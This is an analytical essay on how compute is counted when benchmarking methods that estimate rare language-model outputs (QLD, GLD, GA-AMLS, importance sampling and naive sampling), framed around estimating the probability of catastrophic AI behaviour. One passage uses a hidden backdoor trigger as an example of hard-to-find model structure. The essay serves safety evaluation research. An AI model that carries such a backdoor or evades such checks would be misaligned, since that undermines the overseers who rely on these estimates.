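For each activation, GLD uses the target's logit and the largest logit. Finding the largest requires a full unembedding, which takes 3.2 × 10^12 FLOPs for the pool, but the largest logits are the same for every target and can be stored. Computing the target's logit takes 512 multiply-adds per activation, or 6.7 × 10^7 FLOPs for the pool. Fitting the Gaussian adds less than a million FLOPs. Once the largest logits are stored, each further target takes about a sixth of the compute of one forward pass.

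For GLD, the size of the pool causes the larger distortion. Wu and Hilton gave it 2^16 samples, like the other methods, but they remark that far fewer would do. GLD needs fewer because it estimates only a mean and a standard deviation. If the gaps in the earlier example, with a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 4, really are Gaussian, random error in the fitted mean and standard deviation puts the estimate off by about 7% with 65,536 samples and about 30% with 4,096.

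An error of 30% adds only about 0.04 to the Itakura–Saito loss, and GLD's average loss on the 4-layer model was 2.48. Almost all of that loss must come from the tail not being Gaussian, which more samples can't fix. Counting 65,536 forward passes for GLD therefore overstates the compute it needs by a factor of about 16. An equal budget is fair for methods that keep improving with more compute, but a comparison of how much compute each method requires should count only the smaller pool for GLD. The simplest way to measure that requirement is to plot each method's error against its compute and see where the curve flattens.

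### How GA-AMLS works

GA-AMLS belongs to a family of methods called multilevel splitting, which goes back to Kahn and Harris in 1951. These methods write a small probability as a product of larger ones. To estimate how often a score reaches zero, they choose a rising series of thresholds L_1, L_2, ..., L_K, with L_K = 0, and use

Pr(score ≥ 0) = Pr(score ≥ L_1) × Pr(score ≥ L_2 | score ≥ L_1) × ... × Pr(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

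A probability of 10^-7 could be the product of seven factors of one tenth, and a population of 2,000 is large enough to estimate each factor. The difficulty is getting samples that already satisfy the previous threshold. Multilevel splitting methods such as GA-AMLS get them by copying the samples that passed that threshold and moving the copies.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) used this method to estimate how often random perturbations of an input make a neural network fail. The population consists of inputs, so scoring a member means running the network on it. The method is hard to apply to language models because text is discrete, and one can't move a sentence a small distance in a random direction. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by moving activations, which are lists of real numbers. Their score is the target's logit minus the largest of the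 other logits, and the threshold at each stage is the 60th percentile of the scores or zero, whichever is lower.

The small steps have to keep the activations plausible as well as above the threshold. GA-AMLS therefore whitens the pool and models the whitened coordinates as independent Student-t variables, which have heavier tails than Gaussians. Each step adds random noise and a slight push towards values more likely under this distribution. If a step stays above the threshold, GA-AMLS accepts or rejects it by a rule that keeps the population consistent with the modelled distribution.

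The method runs no backward passes, despite the "gradient" in its name. It pushes the activations using the gradient of the assumed distribution, which for a coordinate with value u is −6u/(5 + u²) and takes a handful of operations to compute. Only the rising threshold moves the activations towards the target.

### What GA-AMLS costs

The scores are where the compute goes. GA-AMLS has to score every activation after every proposed step, and each score takes a full unembedding because any of the other tokens might have the largest logit. One stage therefore costs

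2,000 × 900 × 4.9 × 10^7 ≈ 9 × 10^13 FLOPs

which is nearly four times the cost of collecting the pool. Converting the activations back from whitened coordinates for scoring adds about 1%.

Parulekar and Liu's total of 2.7 × 10^15 FLOPs implies about 30 stages and 54 million scored activations. That is more stages than their description suggests. If 40% of the population passes each threshold, a target with probability 10^-7 needs about 18 stages, and 30 stages would give an estimate near 10^-12, far below every target in the benchmark. If 60% passes, 30 stages give about 2 × 10^-7, which is typical of the targets. So the program may keep 60% at each stage instead of 40%, or it may score some activations more than once. With 18 stages the total would be 1.6 × 10^15 FLOPs, still far more than any of the other methods use.

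The next table gives the work per target for QLD and GA-AMLS in forward-equivalents, using the measured FLOPs. For QLD, it assumes the 2-layer figure for all three models, because the work doesn't depend on the number of layers.

| Model | One unembedding as a share of a forward pass | QLD per target, in forward passes | GA-AMLS per target, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-layer | 21% | 14,400 | 12.8 million |
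| 2-layer | 12% | 8,100 | 6.4 million |
| 4-layer | 6% | 4,300 | 4.3 million |

Both methods need less compute relative to a forward pass on deeper models, because a forward pass takes more arithmetic there while an unembedding takes the same amount. Even on the 4-layer model, one GA-AMLS estimate takes 66 times as much arithmetic as the benchmark's budget of 65,536 forward passes.

Parulekar and Liu report that GA-AMLS uses 800 to 1,000 times as many FLOPs as QLD. They attribute this to doing without QLD's recombination, and recommend the method for cases where low bias matters more than speed. But their settings may well use more compute than the method needs. Each stage has 900 steps, and they found that an activation's score loses its correlation with earlier scores over roughly 9 to 13. This suggests that 900 steps is far more than necessary, but it doesn't prove that 100 would be enough,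 because they checked only a few representative runs and the score could settle faster than the rest of the activation.

When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on the same target, the base-10 logarithm of the estimate typically had a standard deviation of at most 0.10, a factor of about 1.3. Across targets, the error in that logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1, a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000. So nearly all of the error is systematic. Cutting the population from 2,000 to 200 would cut the FLOPs tenfold and should roughly triple the variation between runs, to at most a factor of about 2. This is an extrapolation from how such methods usually behave, but if it holds, GA-AMLS, like GLD, uses most of its compute for precision that its bias makes useless.

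Much of that bias seems to come from the assumed distribution. On the hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu found that estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 1 of 12 targets with their usual Student-t distribution, and for 11 of 12 with a Gaussian. The hexadecimal inputs are the hardest case, and the choice made much less difference on the other two input distributions they checked. Still, changing the shape of the assumed distribution adds almost no FLOPs, and on these inputs it mattered far more than additional steps are likely to.

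### Comparing the work with the passes it replaces

Parulekar and Liu give as one advantage of GA-AMLS that it avoids the compute-heavy backward passes of importance sampling. ITGIS uses 65,536 samples, so it needs at most 65,536 backward passes per target. Even if each takes as much compute as two forward passes, avoiding them saves about 131,000 forward-equivalents. On the 2-layer model, GA-AMLS uses 6.4 million, roughly 50 times as much.

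So work on activations should count as free only after someone has compared its FLOPs with those of the passes it replaces. A rough comparison doesn't require running anything. When unembedding is the main cost, it is enough to count how many activations the method scores and multiply by the cost of one unembedding relative to one forward pass, which is

1 / (1 + 12·L·d·k/V)

For one QLD target on the 2-layer model, this gives 65,536 × 12%, or about 7,800 forward passes, close to the 8,100 from the measured FLOPs. Adding these to a budget of 65,536 could change a ranking only if two methods were already close, but leaving out the 6.4 million for GA-AMLS could change almost any ranking.

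The answer can differ on a large model. For 29-token inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, an unembedding takes about 1/400 of the compute of a forward pass, so scoring 54 million activations would take as much compute as 135,000 forward passes, or about twice the pool. Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS only on the three small models, so it is unknown whether it would work on Llama-3.1-8B with the same population and number of steps. It may need more steps, because its random walk would move through activations with 4,096 entries instead of 512.

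## Dividing shared costs among targets

The compute an estimator needs for a set of m targets has two parts: work that it does once for the whole set, S, and work that it repeats for each target, c. The average cost per target is

S/m + c

A per-target budget gives every target its own allowance, and each estimate has to pay for S + c out of it, as if the other targets didn't exist. A suite budget is one allowance for the whole set, so S comes out of it only once. The choice between them matters because the estimators split their work very differently. For the 2-layer model, in FLOPs:

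| Estimator | Shared, S | Per target, c | Total for 256 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLD | 2.6 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^7 | 2.6 × 10^13 |
| QLD | 2.3 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^12 | 8.8 × 10^14 |
| ITGIS | none | 2.3 × 10^13 | 5.9 × 10^15 |
| MHIS | none | 6.9 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| GA-AMLS | 2.3 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^15 | 6.9 × 10^17 |

The per-target figures come from Parulekar and Liu, except for GLD's. Their ITGIS figure covers only forward passes, which they count as 2.3 × 10^13. The pool requires the same number of forward passes, so I use 2.3 × 10^13 for both for consistency, although the hand calculation for the pool gave 2.4 × 10^13.

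### Which work is reusable

The activation pool of QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS serves every target as long as the model and the input distribution stay the same. If either changes, the program has to collect a new pool.

ITGIS and MHIS build their sampling distributions from the target's own logit, so Wu and Hilton drew separate samples for each target and found these two methods the slowest to test. Targets can share almost none of this computation. ITGIS starts with all its scores at zero, so its first batch of 256 inputs comes from the original distribution and could be reused for every target, but that is only one of 256 batches, and each target still needs its own backward passes on it.

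Still, this separation is partly a choice. The weight p(x)/q(x) doesn't depend on the target, so an input that ITGIS drew while looking for "tree" is also a valid weighted sample for whatever token the model outputs on it. Suppose someone draws 65,536 inputs from each of 256 fixed distributions, one per target, and weights every hit by p divided by the average of the 256 q's. That average is never less than 1/256 of the distribution built for "tree", and there are 256 times as many draws, so the pooled estimate for "tree" is at worst about as noisy as the separate one. It could be much less noisy if related tokens have similar triggers. ITGIS changes its distribution after every batch, which complicates this, and the benchmark doesn't show how large the gain would be.

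Naive Monte Carlo shares all its compute among targets. Every input makes the model output some token, and a program can keep a tally for the whole vocabulary as easily as for one target. Wu and Hilton relied on this to get the probabilities of all tokens from each reference run of 2^32 inputs.

### What QLD saves

For a single target, QLD needs the pool and one round of processing, which comes to 2.6 × 10^13 FLOPs. That is more than the 2.3 × 10^13 counted for ITGIS. With more targets, the average falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

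| Number of targets | QLD, FLOPs per target | ITGIS's cost divided by QLD's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 6.2 × 10^12 | 3.7 |
| 32 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 5.7 |
| 256 | 3.4 × 10^12 | 6.7 |

QLD and ITGIS use equal compute at 1.2 targets, so QLD uses less from the second target on. QLD's small disadvantage at one target may not be real, because the published count for ITGIS seems to omit unembedding. Adding one unembedding per sample raises the ITGIS count to 2.6 × 10^13, the same as QLD's. If the count also includes any compute for ITGIS's backward passes, QLD uses less even for one target.

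The saving looks far larger in model calls than in FLOPs. QLD makes 65,536 calls for 256 targets, or 256 calls each, while ITGIS makes 65,536 for every target, so the ratio is 256. In FLOPs the ratio is about 7, because sharing divides only the compute for the pool. Each target still needs its own intervals, which take 3.3 × 10^12 FLOPs, so the ratio cannot exceed 6.9 however many targets share the pool.

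That ceiling applies to the program that Parulekar and Liu measured. If QLD unembeds the pool once and keeps the logits, most of the per-target work becomes shared, so S rises to 2.6 × 10^13 and c drops to about 2 × 10^10. The average over 256 targets is then 1.2 × 10^11 FLOPs per target, around 190 times less than ITGIS. Rewriting a program this way helps a lot under a suite budget but makes no difference under a per-target budget, because a single target takes 2.6 × 10^13 FLOPs either way.

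For GA-AMLS, by contrast, the shared pool takes less than 1% of the compute needed for one target, so sharing it barely reduces the compute per target. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the compute required may limit very large sweeps over many targets, layers or models. At their median of 408 seconds per target, 256 targets take 29 hours, compared with about 5 hours for ITGIS and 6 minutes for QLD once the pool exists.

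### Naive sampling with a suite budget

ITGIS runs 65,536 forward passes for each of 256 targets, or 2^24 (about 16.8 million) in total. Given the same number of forward passes, naive sampling can run them all on one set of inputs and use that set for every target. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ITGIS's total compute triples, and naive sampling gets about 50 million inputs.

With N samples and a target of probability p, the expected number of hits is Np, and the relative error is about 1/√(Np). This gives:

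| True probability | Expected hits, 2^24 samples | Relative error | Chance of no hit | Expected hits, 3 × 2^24 samples | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 168 | 8% | negligible | 503 | 4% |
| 10^-6 | 17 | 24% | negligible | 50 | 14% |
| 10^-7 | 1.7 | 77% | 19% | 5.0 | 45% |
| 10^-8 | 0.17 | 240% | 85% | 0.50 | 140% |
| 10^-9 | 0.017 | 770% | 98% | 0.05 | 450% |

(Once the expected number of hits is below one, the relative error is an average over many zeros and a few huge overestimates, and the chance of no hit is the more useful number.)

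Naive sampling is now an excellent estimator for probabilities of 10^-6 and above. An error of 24% adds about 0.03 to the Itakura–Saito loss, while MHIS, the best method on the 2-layer model, averaged 1.65 over the full range. For probabilities of 10^-8 and below, naive sampling is nearly as useless as before, and tripling the budget doesn't make it useful.

How much this helps depends on how rare the targets are. Parulekar and Liu sort the 1,951 targets of the 2-layer model by how often each appeared in the 2^32 reference samples. Dividing those counts by 256 gives the expected number of hits from 2^24 naive samples. For 516 targets, about a quarter, that number is roughly 8 or more, which means a relative error of at most 36%. It is between about 1 and 8 for another 465 targets, and below 1 for the remaining 970, half of the total.

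Wu and Hilton used the best constant in place of naive sampling because every target is rarer than one over the number of samples. With 2^24 samples, that threshold would be 6 × 10^-8, and about half of the targets are more common than that. The "constant" baseline therefore depends on giving each target its own sample budget, and anyone who cites the benchmark as evidence that the other methods beat naive sampling needs to mention this condition.

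GA-AMLS does poorly in the same comparison. At 6.4 million forward-equivalents per target, a suite of 256 uses as much compute as 1.6 billion forward passes. Naive sampling with 1.6 billion inputs would hit a target of probability 10^-8 about 16 times, for a relative error of 25%, whereas GA-AMLS's errors vary from target to target by a factor of at least 5. GA-AMLS could improve on naive sampling only for targets with probabilities near 10^-9. It looks much better when compute is measured in seconds. At the pace of ITGIS, which is slowed by backward passes that naive sampling doesn't need, 29 hours is enough for about 95 million inputs, which would hit a 10^-8 target only about once.

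### How large the suite is, and who sets the allowance

A suite budget makes the result depend on how many targets the benchmark's designer chose, which has nothing to do with the estimators. If each target adds 65,536 samples to the common allowance, naive sampling needs about 15 targets to expect ten hits on an output of probability 10^-5, about 153 at 10^-6, and about 1,500 at 10^-7. At 10^-9 it would need more than 150,000, which is three times the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A designer could therefore make naive sampling look good on the more probable half of the range by adding targets, or make it look bad by testing only ten. The benchmark already contains an accidental example, because the hexadecimal distribution has only 159 targets on the 2-layer model. Under this rule, naive sampling would get 10.4 million samples there instead of 16.8 million.

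Basing the allowance on ITGIS is also a choice. If the suite instead gets what QLD uses, 65,536 model calls for all 256 targets, ITGIS has 256 calls per target, which is exactly one batch. It draws that batch before using any gradient, so it would be equivalent to naive sampling. MHIS moves 32 random walks at a time and discards their first 1,024 steps, so with 256 calls each walk would take eight steps, all of them discarded. If the allowance is QLD's total in FLOPs, ITGIS gets about 9,800 forward passes per target, or 38 batches. That might be enough for it to learn something, but nobody has published its accuracy with that allowance.

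With ITGIS's allowance of 5.9 × 10^15 FLOPs, QLD could enlarge its pool only 6.7 times, because the compute for processing grows with the pool. The larger pool would probably improve QLD's accuracy only slightly, since accuracy levels off as samples are added.

### One failure or many outputs

The case for a per-target budget comes from the purpose of the research. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. A single detector, C, looks at each suggestion and outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The task is to estimate one number, the probability that C outputs 1. In Hilton's account of the experiments, a randomly chosen token like "tree" stands in for the catastrophe.

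On this view, the 256 targets are repetitions of the same test, used to average out luck, just as a drug trial enrols many patients although each doctor treats one at a time. In use, an estimator wouldn't have the help it gets from the other 255 targets. Someone worried about one specific failure, with enough compute for 65,536 forward passes, gets 65,536 naive samples, so the hit table for 2^24 samples is irrelevant to them. If they use QLD, all the compute for its pool counts towards their one target.

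For an auditor who wants the probabilities of many outputs, the relevant measure is the total compute for all of them, and methods that start afresh for each target can be wasteful. To audit the whole vocabulary, ITGIS would need 48,262 × 65,536 forward passes, or 3.2 billion, and as many backward passes. The benchmark's brute-force reference run took 4.3 billion forward passes and no backward ones. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ITGIS would use more than twice as much compute as the run it is meant to replace, and would be less accurate for most tokens in the benchmark's range. QLD would need about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOPs, roughly a tenth of the reference run's compute, but would have its usual bias.

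Some studies estimate many quantities at once. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model produces each of many n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Plain sampling generates texts and counts the n-grams in them. The paper's method also uses the next-token probabilities that the model already computes while generating. To estimate an n-gram's count, it can add up, across positions, the probability that the next token will complete the n-gram, whether or not it then does. A single text thus contributes to the estimates for many n-grams that never appear in it, so it would make little sense to count compute as if each n-gram needed its own set of texts. After adjusting for compute, the paper reports about 99% lower variance than plain sampling, as a median over the targets with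 lower estimation uncertainty.

A benchmark score falls between these cases. The person running the benchmark spends compute on the whole suite, but the score is supposed to predict how well a method would do on a single target. The per-target budget is the right one for that prediction, so Wu and Hilton's choice is defensible, but it doesn't support claims about how much compute it takes to estimate many probabilities at once. Publishing S and c separately would let readers use their own m, whether they care about one target or many.

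### When one detector serves many models

One objection to the per-target view is that a catastrophe detector C will be used more than once. The Alignment Research Center assumes that developers can use C to train the model, and it treats a red team (people who search for harmful inputs) as a source of new input distributions. Hilton likewise expects people to adjust the distribution, run the estimator, and select models by the result. A developer might well check 100 versions of a model on 10 distributions each, so it seems natural to divide the shared compute among all 1,000 estimates.

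But QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS can reuse a pool only for the same model and input distribution. The 1,000 estimates involve 1,000 different pairs of model and distribution, each with a single target, so each estimate needs its own pool and m is always 1.

Naive sampling loses its advantage for the same reason. It can estimate the probabilities of 256 tokens at once because they are competing outcomes of the same run, but a run of one version of the model gives no direct information about the next version. Angell and colleagues face this pattern with their 313 harmful queries. They use a single altered model for all of them, so the queries share the compute spent finding it, but each query needs its own 1,000 answers. Brute-force sampling also has to start afresh for each query.

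Samples from one input distribution can sometimes be reweighted and reused for another, as in importance sampling, because the model's output on an input doesn't depend on which distribution the input came from. This works only if the two distributions are close. If the weights at each of 29 independent positions have a relative variance of 10%, the effective number of samples shrinks by a factor of 1.1^29, or about 16. And if the new distribution always starts with a word that the old one never put there, every old sample gets a weight of zero.

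Several detectors on one model and one distribution would come closer to the benchmark's suite, but the saving would be smaller than for tokens. All 256 tokens share the same last activation and unembedding, whereas a detector that is itself a neural network has to process the model's output before classifying it. Wu and Hilton give the example of "writes buggy code", which they would define by asking GPT-4 whether the output has bugs and checking whether the reply ends in YES. A second question, such as one about leaked passwords, would need a second run of GPT-4. The activations just before the final answer would also differ, so QLD would need a separate pool for each question and could share only the work of generating the code.

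The likely safety use therefore looks more like 1,000 separate suites with one target each than a single suite with 1,000 targets. A per-target budget fits this use better, even though the detector is reused.

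## Charging for tuning, calibration and precomputed knowledge

The benchmark's budget covers the model calls that produce an estimate, but some methods also rely on work done beforehand. ITGIS and MHIS each have a temperature, which Wu and Hilton chose by trial runs. They also corrected every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known answers before scoring them. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build estimators that start from a precomputed description of the model's structure. Tuning, curve fitting and precomputation take very different amounts of compute, and none of it counts towards the 65,536 calls.

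### Tuning

If the temperature is too high, ITGIS and MHIS sample almost the original distribution and seldom hit the target. They concentrate on a few promising inputs if it is too low, and miss most of the others that produce the target. Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures on 100 tuning targets for each combination of method, model and distribution, which makes 900 tuning runs for every 256 runs that count towards the score.

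The paper doesn't give the budget of a tuning run. If each run used the full 65,536 calls, counting them would multiply the compute per target by (900 + 256)/256, or about 4.5. On the 2-layer model, ITGIS would then take 1.0 × 10^14 FLOPs per target instead of 2.3 × 10^13, and its compute over 256 targets would rise from about 7 times QLD's to about 30 times. If each run used only 4,096 calls, the compute per target would increase by 22%. QLD and GLD have no temperature to tune, so counting tuning runs adds compute only to the two importance samplers.

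Short tuning runs might well have been enough, because the tuning targets had probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3. Estimating their true probabilities also takes little compute. Ten million forward passes of naive sampling, as many model calls as about 150 full runs, are enough to estimate every probability in that range to within about 10%, and the same passes can be used for all 100 targets and both methods. Parulekar and Liu chose the settings of GA-AMLS on targets in the same range, and they point out that such tuning needs no privileged knowledge of the extreme tail.

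However, a temperature chosen for common targets may be wrong for rare ones. Suppose, as a toy case, that the target's logit is Gaussian and the model outputs the target whenever the logit passes a fixed threshold. A good temperature moves the average logit up to the threshold, and it is inversely proportional to the number of standard deviations between them. The threshold is 3.7 standard deviations above the average for a probability of 10^-4 and 5.6 for 10^-8, so the rarer target needs a temperature about a third lower. Real logits aren't Gaussian, but rarer targets probably still need lower temperatures, in which case the benchmark somewhat understates how well ITGIS and MHIS can perform.

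Tuning GA-AMLS takes far more compute per trial. Parulekar and Liu compared several rules for moving the activations, usually with 750 steps per stage. A target of probability 10^-4 takes about 18 stages if 60% of the population survives each one, so trying one configuration on 100 targets takes about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOPs, six times as much as all 900 ITGIS runs at full budget. But the same rule and type of assumed distribution performed best on every input distribution and model size they tried. Such settings need to be chosen only once, whereas Wu and Hilton chose a new temperature for every combination of input distribution and model size.

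To equalize compute during tuning, Parulekar and Liu gave a plain random walk 1,500 steps and the gradient-guided rules 750, reasoning that gradients take extra compute. But for the rule they finally adopted, the gradient takes almost no compute compared with the unembedding that every step needs, so the random walk got about twice as much compute. Its tuning loss was still typically 2.1 times as high, so a fairer split would have strengthened the case for their choice.

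Tuning adds much more compute per estimate when there is only one target. ITGIS would need 901 full runs, or 59 million model calls, to produce one estimate. Naive sampling with 59 million calls would hit a target of probability 10^-7 about six times, for a relative error of 41%, and it needs no temperature or backward passes. In the benchmark, the temperature for rarer tokens can be tuned on more common ones, but a catastrophe detector that outputs only 0 or 1 has no more common outputs to use for tuning. Its user would have to borrow a temperature from another problem without knowing whether it fits.

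### Correcting estimates with known answers

The curve that Wu and Hilton applied to the raw estimates has the form

corrected estimate = a·x^c + b

where x is the raw estimate. They chose a, b and c to minimize the Itakura–Saito loss, with a separate fit for each method and distribution. To avoid scoring a fit on the data behind it, they left out one target at a time, fitted the curve to the others, and scored the corrected estimate of the one left out. So a target's own answer never affects its correction, but the answers for its neighbours do.

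Each of the three numbers corrects a different fault. The constant b replaces zeros with something positive. The factor a removes any consistent bias, so an estimator that is always ten times too high has a raw loss of 1.4 and a corrected loss of zero. The exponent c can remove a bias that grows as outputs get rarer. For example, if an estimator is right at 10^-5 and 100 times too high at 10^-9, and the error grows steadily in between on a logarithmic scale, setting a = 10^5, b = 0 and c = 2 corrects it exactly.

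The corrected score therefore measures how well a method's estimates distinguish common targets from rare ones, and depends little on whether the raw numbers are right. It also has a ceiling, because with a = 0 the curve returns the best constant whatever the method's estimates are. So even a useless estimator scores about as well as the constant, which is why the 2024 losses on the 4-layer model all fall between 1.48 and 2.62.

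Fitting three numbers takes almost no compute, but the answers they are fitted to come from 2^32 forward passes for each model and distribution. Divided among 256 targets, that is 2^24 passes each, or 256 times the budget of the estimate being corrected. The reference run also makes the correction unnecessary, because it already provides a direct estimate for every target in the benchmark.

Parulekar and Liu object to the procedure because, in deployment, the fit would require the answers that the estimator is supposed to supply. Their own evaluation also uses the reference probabilities, but only to score estimates, not to change them. They consider this a much weaker requirement because every benchmark needs known answers.

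The fit is defensible for benchmarking because every method gets the same help and the results are all on one scale. Without it, one unlucky zero would outweigh hundreds of good estimates, and a method with a simple, fixable bias would look worse than one with unpredictable errors. A researcher choosing which approach to develop may care more about the unpredictable errors, because a later version can remove a known bias. However, the fit helps most with methods that often return zero, and it can't help someone who has one target and no known answers to fit to.

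Fitting the correction on the common targets from tuning might take less compute, since their answers take only ten million passes. The curve would then have to extrapolate from probabilities above 10^-5 to those below it. QLD's overestimates get worse as targets get rarer, so a correction learned on common targets could easily be too small. The constant b would transfer worst, because a value that suits targets near 10^-4 could be thousands of times too high for a target at 10^-9.

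### The ranking without the correction

To score raw estimates, Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from q to p

The small shift ε keeps the integral finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

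The averages over the eight distributions, with α = 1.5, were these:

| Estimator | 1-layer | 2-layer | 4-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |

On the 4-layer model in 2024, MHIS had the lowest loss of the three older methods and QLD the highest. Here QLD has the lowest by a wide margin, which reverses the conclusion that importance sampling beats activation extrapolation. MHIS still beats ITGIS.

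At least three things changed besides the correction. The loss is different, the QLD code no longer has its bug, and ITGIS and MHIS ran with the temperatures from 2024, which Wu and Hilton chose before this loss existed. The shape of the loss probably doesn't explain QLD's gain. With α = 2, the loss differs from the 2024 loss only by the shift, and QLD averaged 857 on the 4-layer model, compared with 279,000 for MHIS and 538,000 for ITGIS. The bug fix is harder to rule out, because the published scores don't include the old QLD code without the correction or the fixed code with it. Running the fixed code through the 2024 procedure would show how much of QLD's gain comes from the fix.

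Zeros explain much of the gap. For α = 1.5, working out the integral at p = 0 gives a penalty of about 2√(q/ε) − 4. Parulekar and Liu used ε = 3.5 × 10^-12, which leads to the following penalties:

| True probability | Loss for answering zero | Loss for being 100 times too high or too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 3,400 | 16 |
| 10^-7 | 330 | 16 |
| 10^-9 | 30 | 16 |

A zero for a target at 10^-7 thus adds as much loss as about 20 estimates that are each wrong by a factor of 100. An estimator that always answered zero would have an average loss of about 720 on evenly spaced targets, close to the 707 of ITGIS. But ITGIS must have done better than constant zeros on at least some of the more common targets, because its loss with α = 2 was about a sixth of theirs, and with α = 2 a zero adds the most loss on those targets.

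The size of the penalty for an estimate of zero depends on the choice of ε. When the true probability is 10^-7, raising ε a hundredfold cuts the loss from about 330 to 30. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD at α = 1.5 hardly changed. The losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply, however, and at the largest values of ε these methods shifted position relative to GA-AMLS and QLD.

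Under this loss, without the correction, a fixed guess beats all four estimators on all three models in the same table. Every target in the benchmark has a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5, so always guessing 10^-7 would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100 or give a loss above about 16. All the average losses in the α = 1.5 results are higher than that, including the 17 for GA-AMLS on the 1-layer model. On evenly spaced targets, the fixed guess would have an average loss of about 4.6.

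The guess does well because, unlike the estimators, it uses the range from which Wu and Hilton drew the targets. That range comes from the reference run, so although the guess itself takes no compute, it depends on 2^32 forward passes. The 2024 correction gave every method this information through the fit. Removing the correction makes the test more realistic, but it also heavily penalizes ITGIS and MHIS for reporting an empty search as zero. A user who knew roughly how rare the event was could avoid most of this penalty by reporting a small positive number instead. The uncorrected scores therefore reflect each program's raw output fairly, but they are a poor measure of what a sensible person could conclude from it.

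### Advice about the model

A temperature is one number and the correction is three, but a setup could also give an estimator much more detailed information. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows for this in a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that whatever random sampling can estimate, a mechanistic method can estimate at least as well if it receives the right advice about the model. A mechanistic method deduces its answer from the model's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, though the term has no formal definition yet. If the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the method has checked, the method may not conclude that the average is near 1 without some further reason.

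The conjecture compares the estimator with sampling at equal compute. For any number N, the estimator may take as long as N forward passes, up to a constant factor, and its squared error must be no larger than that of an average over N samples. The estimator may also use advice about as large as the model.

Advice is allowed because some structure is very hard to find. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently. There may be no efficient way to tell whether a model contains one, but with advice that identifies the backdoor, estimating how often it fires could be easy. He says that in the practical algorithms so far, advice might be, for example, a decomposition of a weight matrix.

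Advice can save an estimator an enormous amount of sampling. The Alignment Research Center imagines a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 inputs to see it happen. An estimator that knows about the three conditions and their independence can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results. But this comparison leaves out the compute used to discover the conditions and establish that they are independent. If that took 10^12 forward passes, the method would still need about a million times fewer passes than sampling, but the 3 million samples would be a negligible part of its total.

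If advice is unrestricted and isn't counted as compute, the comparison is meaningless, because the advice can contain the answer and the estimator can read it out with no error and almost no computation. Limiting the advice's length doesn't help much. The layers of the benchmark's 2-layer model have about 6.3 million weights. A list of the probabilities of all 48,262 tokens would take less than 1% as many numbers, and lists for all eight distributions would take about 6%.

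The Alignment Research Center closes this loophole by asking a random question after fixing the advice. The model gets a second input, called the context, and on average over random contexts, the estimator has to do as well as sampling. A context of 100 random bits allows about 10^30 possible questions, far too many to list their answers in advance. The requirement covers the average because a particular context could encode an arbitrarily difficult problem that the advice has no room to address. The benchmark can't use this method directly because it has only eight distributions and one vocabulary, so a list prepared in advance could cover every possible question.

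Random questions stop the advice from being a list of answers, but they don't account for the compute needed to find it. The main version of the conjecture leaves this compute out, since it only requires that the advice exist. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this is of little use by itself and proposes a second version, "train and explain", in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside the model's training and builds up the advice as the model's structure develops. The algorithm may take at most a constant factor longer than training. If it takes exactly as long, it doubles the total compute, which the Center considers a small increase to accept for avoiding catastrophe.

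The estimator doesn't have to check that the advice is true. Suppose training tried many random settings and kept one whose average output was unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm has access to this history and can report the high average, but there may be no short proof of it. If the conjecture required checkable advice, the Alignment Research Center would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which it doesn't expect to be feasible. Even counting only the weights in the 2-layer model's layers, that would increase 65,536 forward passes to 4 × 10^11, nearly 100 times the benchmark's reference run.

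So far this is mostly a question for future methods. Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on untrained random networks, which have no learned structure, so their method needs no advice and the published compute figures don't omit any. The Center has been working on advice for two-layer networks with a trained second layer. Hilton says the principle hasn't been shown to hold for realistic transformers, where an algorithm would have to find and use a great deal of learned structure.

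### When setup pays for itself

Let F be the compute for a setup, c the compute for each later use, and r the compute that a rival method needs for the same accuracy without the setup. The setup has paid for itself after

F / (r − c)

uses. If r is no larger than c, it never does. To apply the rule, a reader needs to know F, how many uses it has served, and what forces someone to do it again.

The next table does this for the benchmark, with compute measured in ITGIS runs of 65,536 model calls each. The assumption, for illustration, is that the setup halves the number of runs needed for a given accuracy, so each use saves one run.

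| Setup | Cost, in runs | Uses before it pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a temperature, full-length trials | 900 | 900 |
| Choosing a temperature, trials of 4,096 calls | 56 | 56 |
| Reference answers for the correction | 65,536 | 65,536 |

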